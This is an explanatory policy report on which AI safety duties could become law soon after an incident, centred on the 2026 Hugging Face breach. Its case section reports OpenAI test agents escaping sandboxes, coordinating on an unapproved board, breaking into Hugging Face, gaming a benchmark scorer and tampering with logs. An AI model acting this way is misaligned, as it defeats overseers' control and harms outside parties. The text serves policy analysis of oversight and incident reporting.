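# Which AI safety measures could be required by law soon after a major AI incident

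## What makes a safety measure ready to be required by law

AI safety measures are practices meant to keep AI from doing serious harm. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, report accidents to a government, allow outside audits, restrict who may use the most hazardous functions, or maintain a working way to shut the model down. Companies adopted many of these practices as voluntary commitments, which they can drop. A mandate is a legal duty backed by penalties or other enforcement. The European Union, China and some US states have already made a few of these measures mandatory, and a major AI accident would probably bring pressure for more within weeks.

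After a major incident, legislators usually choose among existing proposals. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. The bills range from deepfakes to biased decision software to rogue AI. But there may be far fewer proposals that an inspector could enforce within a few months and that would have made a difference to the accident.

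### Why an accident opens the way for a law

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how major policy change happens. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises it as three separate processes: problems catch lawmakers' attention, specialists work on solutions, and politics determines whether anyone in power wants to act. Major change needs all three to meet during a short "window of opportunity", and most such windows close before anyone uses them. Attention can shift overnight, but solutions usually take far longer because researchers, officials and lobbyists have to argue over a proposal and trim it until enough of them accept it. Advocates therefore finish their proposals early and wait for a problem to attach them to. Kingdon also claimed that lawmakers may keep attending to a problem only if they know a solution exists. After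 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress took about 17 months to require double hulls on new tankers, a design that governments had been arguing about since the 1970s.

The multiple streams account describes how laws get made, but it can't predict which accident will produce one. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counts 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply the account, and repeats the complaint that scholars share its vocabulary but not its definitions. The account does explain why having finished proposals ready matters so much when an accident happens. It also implies that if advocates attach existing proposals to new problems, the proposal that wins may have little to do with what went wrong.

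### How a duty comes to bind, and how fast

A government can require a safety measure by passing a statute, writing an agency rule under an existing statute, issuing an emergency order, or using an existing power in a new way. These routes differ greatly in speed.

Laws can pass very quickly after a crisis. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates should prepare for an AI crisis, describes three US cases. In 2008 Congress passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bank rescue, within days, working from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. The PATRIOT Act passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks and adopted surveillance proposals that had lacked political support. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act took longer. In December 2020 the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders entered US government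 networks through a software update. Congress passed the act in March 2022, drawing heavily on the 80-odd recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public.

These cases are less encouraging for AI than they look, because an AI safety mandate would impose a new duty on private companies, and only the cyber act centred on one. The bank rescue gave the government money to spend, and the PATRIOT Act mostly gave it powers. The cyber act was also the slowest of these laws, and its duty did not bind companies as soon as the president signed it. Congress gave the cybersecurity agency CISA two years to propose a rule setting out the details, then another 18 months to finish it.

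That is fairly typical of agency rules. A year is quick for a significant US rule and several years is common, because the agency has to publish a draft, take comments and answer them, knowing that a court may review the result. In an emergency, an agency can skip the draft stage for "good cause" and issue a binding rule immediately, but that rule is easier to challenge in court. Ordinary legislation in Europe is no faster. The EU's AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force, with most duties starting later.

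A regulator can issue an emergency order within days, but only if the law already gives it the authority to do so. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash. It could do so because Congress had long ago given it authority over aircraft in US airspace.

The remaining option is for a government to stretch an existing power to cover AI. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring safety reports from developers of the largest AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, showing that requirements imposed this way can be removed as quickly as they are introduced.

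A mandate can bind companies within months of an accident only if the statute itself specifies what they must do, or if an agency already had the legal authority and a nearly finished rule before the accident. A law that leaves an agency to work out the requirements for AI companies will probably not bind any company within a year.

### The six readiness questions

Kingdon judged whether a proposal would survive by asking if it would work, if specialists accept its values, if its cost is tolerable, if the public would go along, and if elected officials might be receptive. These are good tests of what can pass, but none covers whether anyone could tell a company that complies from one that doesn't. The six questions below give more weight to what happens after a law passes, and the following sections apply them to every measure.

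Smoke alarms are an example of a safety measure that was ready to be required by law. Since 1 October 2015, private landlords in England have had to fit one on every storey with living space, and local councils can fine a landlord up to £5,000 for ignoring an order to comply.

| Readiness question | What a bad answer looks like | The smoke-alarm duty |
|---|---|---|
| Can the duty be defined? | The text asks for "adequate" safety and each firm decides what that means | One alarm on every storey with living space |
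| Can compliance be checked? | The inspector has only the firm's word | Press the test button |
| Are there people to check it? | The few who know how all work for the firms | Council housing officers already inspect rented homes, and tenants can press the button too |
| Would it have mattered in the incident? | The duty addresses some other failure | Yes, if a fire broke out while people slept; no, if the building collapsed |
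| How soon could it bind? | The equipment, staff or standard does not exist yet | Parliament gave final approval in September 2015 and the duty began in October |
| Can it be revised? | Only a new act of the legislature can change the required method | Ministers amended the regulations in 2022 to require carbon monoxide alarms near gas boilers as well |

Even the alarm requirement has limits, because a landlord has to show only that the alarm worked on the day the tenancy began, and the battery can die a month later. But everyone agrees on what a working alarm does, and pressing the test button comes close to checking that. With AI, the gap between what an inspector can check and the outcome the law is meant to achieve is much wider.

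Technical feasibility and checkable compliance need separate treatment. A measure is technically feasible if a competent developer could carry it out, and its compliance is checkable if an outsider could confirm that the developer did. Training models to refuse harmful requests is clearly feasible, since every large developer does it. An inspector can send a few thousand harmful requests and count the refusals, but will learn only how the model responded to those requests that week, and little about requests nobody thought of. Conversely, an inspector can confirm in a minute that a company has published a safety policy, but the policy may change nothing. The easiest duties to enforce are often duties to produce documents, so when compliance with a measure is easy to check, it is important to examine whether the measure would have made a difference.

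### What experts called feasible in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of specialists that can at first look like a list of measures ready to enact. Of the 303 specialists invited, 76 (25 percent) completed the questionnaire and another 29 started but did not finish it. About four in five respondents worked in universities or non-profit organisations, and 8 percent worked in industry, compared with 17 percent of those invited.

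The team had drawn its measures from the literature and cut an earlier list of 37 to 27. Respondents rated how much each would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful discrimination. They could also mark a measure as not feasible, and they picked the ten they thought would work best together.

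At least 91 percent of survey respondents treated each of the 27 measures as feasible. The most doubted was know-your-customer screening, in which developers verify who their customers are, but only 9 percent considered it infeasible. Incident reporting, which the survey combined with sharing security information, rated highest overall, with 70 to 91 percent agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. Between 62 and 87 percent agreed that audits by outsiders before release would work, and 64 percent included such audits among the ten measures they chose, more than chose any other measure. Respondents rated technical methods for changing a model's behaviour lower. Only about 37 percent agreed that harmlessness training, which teaches a model not to act dangerously, would effectively reduce disruption of critical sectors.

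The survey is a good record of what one group of specialists believed about the leading models of August 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Developers have since built far more capable models, so the survey is now of historical interest.

The feasibility figures from the survey by Uuk and colleagues don't show that a measure is ready to be required by law. The survey defined "not feasible" to mean that the science or technology was too immature for robust use. It also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. It therefore didn't test whether compliance can be checked or whether there are people to check it. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions probably made the results too optimistic. In written comments on audits, some respondents pointed to the lack of standard evaluation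 methods and the difficulty of finding auditors who are both expert and independent. No respondent called advanced information security infeasible, yet an outsider would struggle to confirm that a company's defences could hold off a foreign intelligence service.

### Different disasters call for different duties

*The Pre-Positioning Problem* lists four events that could lead to legislation: a major cyberattack by or with AI, an AI-assisted biological or chemical weapon, a campaign of AI-generated disinformation, and loss of control over an AI system. A measure that would have helped in one of these events can be nearly useless in another.

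An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the useful duties are those that require the developer to contain its agents and warn the victim quickly. A duty to test before release could fail to prevent the attack, because an agent can do its damage during the tests. If a criminal had directed the attack through a public product, the law would instead need to address who had access to the hacking ability.

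The danger with a biological weapon comes from a person using the model, so filters on questions and answers, identity checks, and tests of what the model can teach all address it directly. These measures stop being effective if the developer publishes the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. A report filed after an outbreak would mostly help the investigators. The specialists surveyed by Uuk and colleagues also considered filtering more useful against some risks than others, with 84 percent agreeing that it would reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and 51 percent agreeing that it would reduce harm to democratic processes.

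After an incident of mass deception, such as fake recordings of a head of government released on the eve of an election, the relevant measures would include labels and other marks that show where a file came from, and duties on the platforms that spread the fakes. People can make convincing fakes without a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, so a law that covers only frontier developers could miss whoever supplied the tool.

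Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Testing for such behaviour, monitoring inside the company and a working shutdown procedure would help. Screening customers and labelling fakes may not, because there may be no bad customer or fake involved. Legislators would also be most tempted after such an incident to require an alignment method, a technique meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. These methods are new, and a law requiring one could keep it in force after better ones exist.

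Real incidents will not fit neatly into the four types. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, expect AI crises to cascade, as when a cyberattack sets off a market panic. They also describe a disaster that fits none of the types, in which the few companies that supply AI models fail at the same moment and take banks and hospitals down with them. Backup systems would help in that case, but safety testing might not. In the first weeks after a breach, people could also disagree about whether the cause was poor security, careless testing or a model out of control, and each explanation favours a different bill.

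### What to prepare before a warning shot

Writers on AI policy call an AI incident a warning shot if it does serious harm, or nearly does, and convinces people that something worse could follow. Most of them agree that the shock alone will not produce good rules. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that crises speed up the use of existing institutions and procedures but rarely create them. The response to Chernobyl fits this pattern, since two international conventions on nuclear accidents followed within five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host the negotiations. But the 2011 Fukushima accident led only to a non-binding action plan, even though the agency still existed, so having an institution in place helps but does not guarantee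 binding rules.

In recommendations published with its study, the London institute Chatham House says governments should draft agreements in advance, with the central obligations fixed and the rest in modules they can match to the crisis. The precedent is an amendment phasing down certain refrigerant gases, which the United States had drafted years before countries adopted it at Kigali in 2016. Chatham House also recommends emergency powers that take effect under preset conditions, let officials demand data and temporarily restrict an AI system, and remain subject to the courts. It says public AI safety institutes, many of which now only advise, should get funding and a formal role in a crisis.

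*The Pre-Positioning Problem* focuses more on persuasion. It recommends writing proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and spending years getting to know the congressional staff who draft bills. A student's opinion column in The Progressive goes further, calling for complete bills to be written in advance and for the government to already have legal authority to shut down a dangerous system. It criticizes California for requiring companies to report an AI catastrophe without giving any public body the power to act on the report.

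A think tank can write a bill in a few weeks, but hiring and training people who can examine a frontier model takes much longer, and a legislature cannot create that expertise by passing a law after an accident. An article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, written after Anthropic's Mythos model showed a jump in hacking ability, urges the US government to recruit technical staff and decide how to evaluate openly released models before another such jump. Otherwise, the article warns, officials could be left with no option but a crackdown, or no option but to accept the model.

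## What was already drafted when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The events of July to December 2026 are the nearest thing so far to a test of the idea that legislators respond to an incident with measures that are already drafted. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Two days later, six members of the House of Representatives introduced a broad safety bill. The White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement 70 days after the disclosure. By 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure, Congress had not passed any law that binds frontier developers.

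### The breach and who found it

The agents escaped during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no connection to the internet. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models got around those controls. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

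No human attacker was directing the agents. Hugging Face investigated its own side of the breach, and Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been searching its datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reached a slightly different view with Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. After a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.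 About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI learned almost by accident that its own agents were the intruders. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The programmer Willison (2026) pieced this sequence together in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

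OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* recounts that the behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier. OpenAI came to regard the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, could not check most of that history. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 August, when both reports came out, that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

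In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the guardrails it already used on its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had the missing safeguard but had not applied it to its own research. A law requiring companies to monitor internal tests as closely as public products would be fairly easy to write, though the evidence that it would have worked comes from OpenAI itself.

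### The bill that appeared on day 2

On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. One of them, Erin Houchin, cited that week's breakout as the kind of incident that should not stay secret. But the sponsors had developed the bill as part of a larger project, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

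The same six members had published that larger text as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, about a month before the agents got loose. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the government, and pay for regular checks by independent verification organizations, which are private auditors licensed by the government. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The July bill kept the published risk plans, the audits and the incident reports, so the sponsors had settled its main requirements before the breach.

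They had also decided how to move the draft through the House. The full version covered everything from school curricula to research funding and would have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they therefore split it up and sent the safety provisions, as the FRONTIER Act, to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

This closely matches Kingdon's account of advocates who finish a solution and wait for a problem. As he would have predicted, the bill fits the breach only loosely. The June draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so much of the bill would have applied only on the argument that a model able to escape could do far worse. The provision closest to what went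 wrong required a developer's plan to cover models in internal use, including the risk that a model would circumvent oversight.

The sponsors may have added an important power in the seven weeks between the two texts. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Roll Call's long summary of the June draft doesn't mention this power.

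### From disclosure to December

Nothing in the table below placed a legal duty on a frontier developer.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −47 | 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft |
| 0 | 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role in the breach |
| 2 | 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 36 | 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
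| 50 | 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
| 57 | 16 September | Twenty advocacy groups send the Senate their minimum demands; 107 House Democrats ask the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards |
| 70 | 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |
| 105 | 3 November | Democrats win majorities in both chambers, to take office in January |
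| 121 | 19 November | Three House members release an outline of the SAFE AI Act |
| 135 | 3 December | The White House announces the accord's first deadlines; Senator Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act |
| 136 | 4 December | Three frontier safety proposals compete in Congress, and none has passed |

The House had a finished bill on day 2, but the Senate was still negotiating one on day 55. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, might introduce a bill within a week. Gold's sources considered it the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of its terms. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the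 aim of preventing catastrophe, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. By 9 October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the bill as a long way from a deal, and senators had left for the pre-election recess without advancing a package (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

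A finished draft helped the House sponsors introduce a bill quickly but did much less to get it passed. Obernolte told an audience in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a bill combining the pieces of the June draft. None of the pieces had reached the House floor by then, and he called the process "frustratingly slow". In late November, the lawyer Tam confirmed in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the federal proposals had not yet become law. On 4 December, AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law.

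Much of the delay came from a dispute over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The June draft proposed three years of preemption for anything that regulates how AI models are built. Saxena calls this the provision that drew the most opposition. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" on the day the draft appeared. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, was still objecting in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him telling a panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Preemption has little to do with whether an agent can escape a sandbox, but advocates who keep a bill ready for a crisis also take on the existing disputes over it.

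### What the states had already enacted

Several states were ahead of Congress on AI safety legislation before the breach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 passed in late May, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Tam notes that its annual independent audits begin only in 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

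When the agents broke out, California's frontier safety law was the only one in those four states already in force with a reporting duty. The other laws show how long a binding duty can take to take effect, even after legislators agree on it. Illinois passed its audit requirement at least a year and a half before the first year in which audits will happen.

California's legislature kept working on AI bills after the breach. By 9 September it had passed SB 813, on how to recognise qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors, and sent both to the governor. OpenAI endorsed them that day along with two other bills, and admitted that it had declined to support some of the four in the past, so those bills were not responses to the breach either. It attributed its change of mind to the recent jump in what its models could do. According to *Policy can still work on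 short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California unveiled further proposals in November, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

### The White House accord

President Trump responded with a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, which resemble the way listed companies check their accounts. The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to a White House statement reported by the broadcaster CNA (2026).

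| Layer | What the companies agreed to in September | What they agreed to do by a date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for setting up the controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027 |
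| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

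The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility that legislators will later turn its measures into law, but it creates no legal requirement. No regulator can fine a company for breaking its public promise to the president to hire an auditor by New Year's Day. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

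Under the accord, all six companies should have an external auditor by day 163, sooner than any of the bills could require one. Illinois will not require one until 2028. Outsiders could confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but they would have a much harder time telling whether the auditor found anything, because the reports go to the company's own directors.

The promise about alignment is the hardest to check. By 31 December the companies are to announce how they will set up controls that "monitor the alignment of models" in critical areas, so that models do not enter digital systems in unexpected ways. Preventing unexpected entry is a reasonably concrete aim, and the Hugging Face break-in is an obvious example of what the controls are meant to stop. But monitoring alignment depends on measuring whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, and the December terms leave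 each company to work out its own standard.

### Three positions on who should set the rules

The administration's preference for self-policing predates the breach. Days before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an executive order creating voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. Senator Schiff gave the main argument against this approach on 8 October, as reported in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He doubts that voluntary restraint will last, because a company that spends more time on safety could fall behind rivals that don't.

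On day 50, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane wanted common testing requirements, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident reporting, all limited to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. He also proposed requiring a developer whose model breaks through another organisation's security during testing to tell the victim promptly in writing. This proposal fits the Hugging Face breach better than most of the FRONTIER Act does, but OpenAI has more reason than any other company to want a say in how Congress writes the rule.

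Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took longer to settle on a public position. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a far more demanding outline, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The outline included risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block a model, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. The wider industry was less keen. NetChoice, a technology trade group,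 had generally supported the June draft but worried that its audits and data-sharing rules would expose trade secrets.

In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for what they regarded as the minimum. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted independent evaluation to be mandatory, including before a company deploys a model internally, and federal law to be a floor that states can build on. The accord meets none of these demands, since the companies set their own standards, the audits are voluntary, and it has no bearing on state law.

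Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go further than these demands. In September they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

### The competing bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares the leading federal proposals and describes a common design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would preempt stronger state laws, so the advocates had won the summer's main argument.

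The FRONTIER Act was still under consideration, but Trahan had revised it and Obernolte had not signed on to the new version. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the changes expanded incident reporting and added audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement. In July, a Los Angeles Times columnist had called the original the strongest federal regulation of the industry yet (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). Four months later, Hashim and colleagues ranked the revised version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

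Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would rely on independent verification organizations for testing.

The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, came from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different bill.) *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a response to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their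 models take against third parties, such as Hugging Face. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to address that directly.

The breach and the months after it produced new ideas that went well beyond what had been drafted by June, but most would be slow to take effect. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress had passed it on 4 December, those measures would have taken effect in June 2028.

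### Why this is only a partial test

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An incident that killed hundreds of people would put far more pressure on Congress, which might then get past a dispute over state law in a week. The 136 days are therefore better evidence of how Congress responds to a serious warning than of how it would respond to a disaster.

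The Hugging Face breach was one of several warnings. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered outside systems without authorisation, and Meta reported a testing incident. In September a researcher who was leaving Anthropic warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold reports that this startled some lawmakers into paying attention. It is hard to say how much of September's activity in Congress the breach alone would have caused.

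In an exit poll from the midterm elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though some of them were angry about electricity and land rather than rogue agents. The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, which probably strengthened the December proposals and may have weakened the case for a quick compromise before they took over.

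On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, then returned as chief executive 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Members of both parties responded mainly by pressing for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, which would not have helped Hugging Face. But Senator Elizabeth Warren also used the scandal to argue that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves, four weeks before the first deadlines under an accord that Huang had signed.

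## Reporting AI incidents to the government

Incident-reporting rules require a company to tell a public authority when its AI system causes serious harm, and some also cover near misses. Few people oppose the idea. The specialists surveyed by Uuk and colleagues rated reporting above every other measure, California has required it since January 2026, and OpenAI asked Congress for a national requirement in September. Legislators disagree far more about which events a company should have to report. California's emergency office decided that the state's rule did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The rule also would not have covered an earlier case, in which an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government server.

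### What the duty consists of

California's SB 53, which is already in force, requires every frontier developer to report AI incidents to the government. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Failing to report carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so smaller frontier developers must report but cannot be fined if they don't.

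Next comes the trigger. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, and someone dies or is injured.
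4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under the first item, a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its most capable model until someone was hurt as a result.

The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Cal OES report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report if it learns more, so it doesn't have to finish its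 investigation first.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public doesn't see them. Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES or the attorney general may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing trade secrets and security. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an anonymized yearly summary.

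After a developer reports an incident, Cal OES must review the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents, enter a laboratory or order a repair. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself.

### How the other rules differ

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main legal definitions. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

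The European Union's AI Act has two sets of rules for reporting incidents. Article 73 will cover "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what the system is for, such as screening job applicants or running a medical device. It sets shorter deadlines for more serious harms. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice specifies deadlines in days, but developers must report serious incidents even if they don't sign it.

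The FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, keeps California's four categories but drops the requirement that someone be hurt for two of them, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks that have not yet led to an incident. The summary sets no deadline for developers' reports. Its 72-hour deadline applies to independent verification organizations, which would have to refer imminent catastrophic risks to the Commerce Secretary within that time.

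| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Four categories, two of which require a death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same four categories | 72 hours |
| Article 73 (EU, high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
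| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | Similar harms, plus a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Four categories; theft of weights and loss of control count without an injury | None in the sponsors' summary |

### The Medicare portal breach

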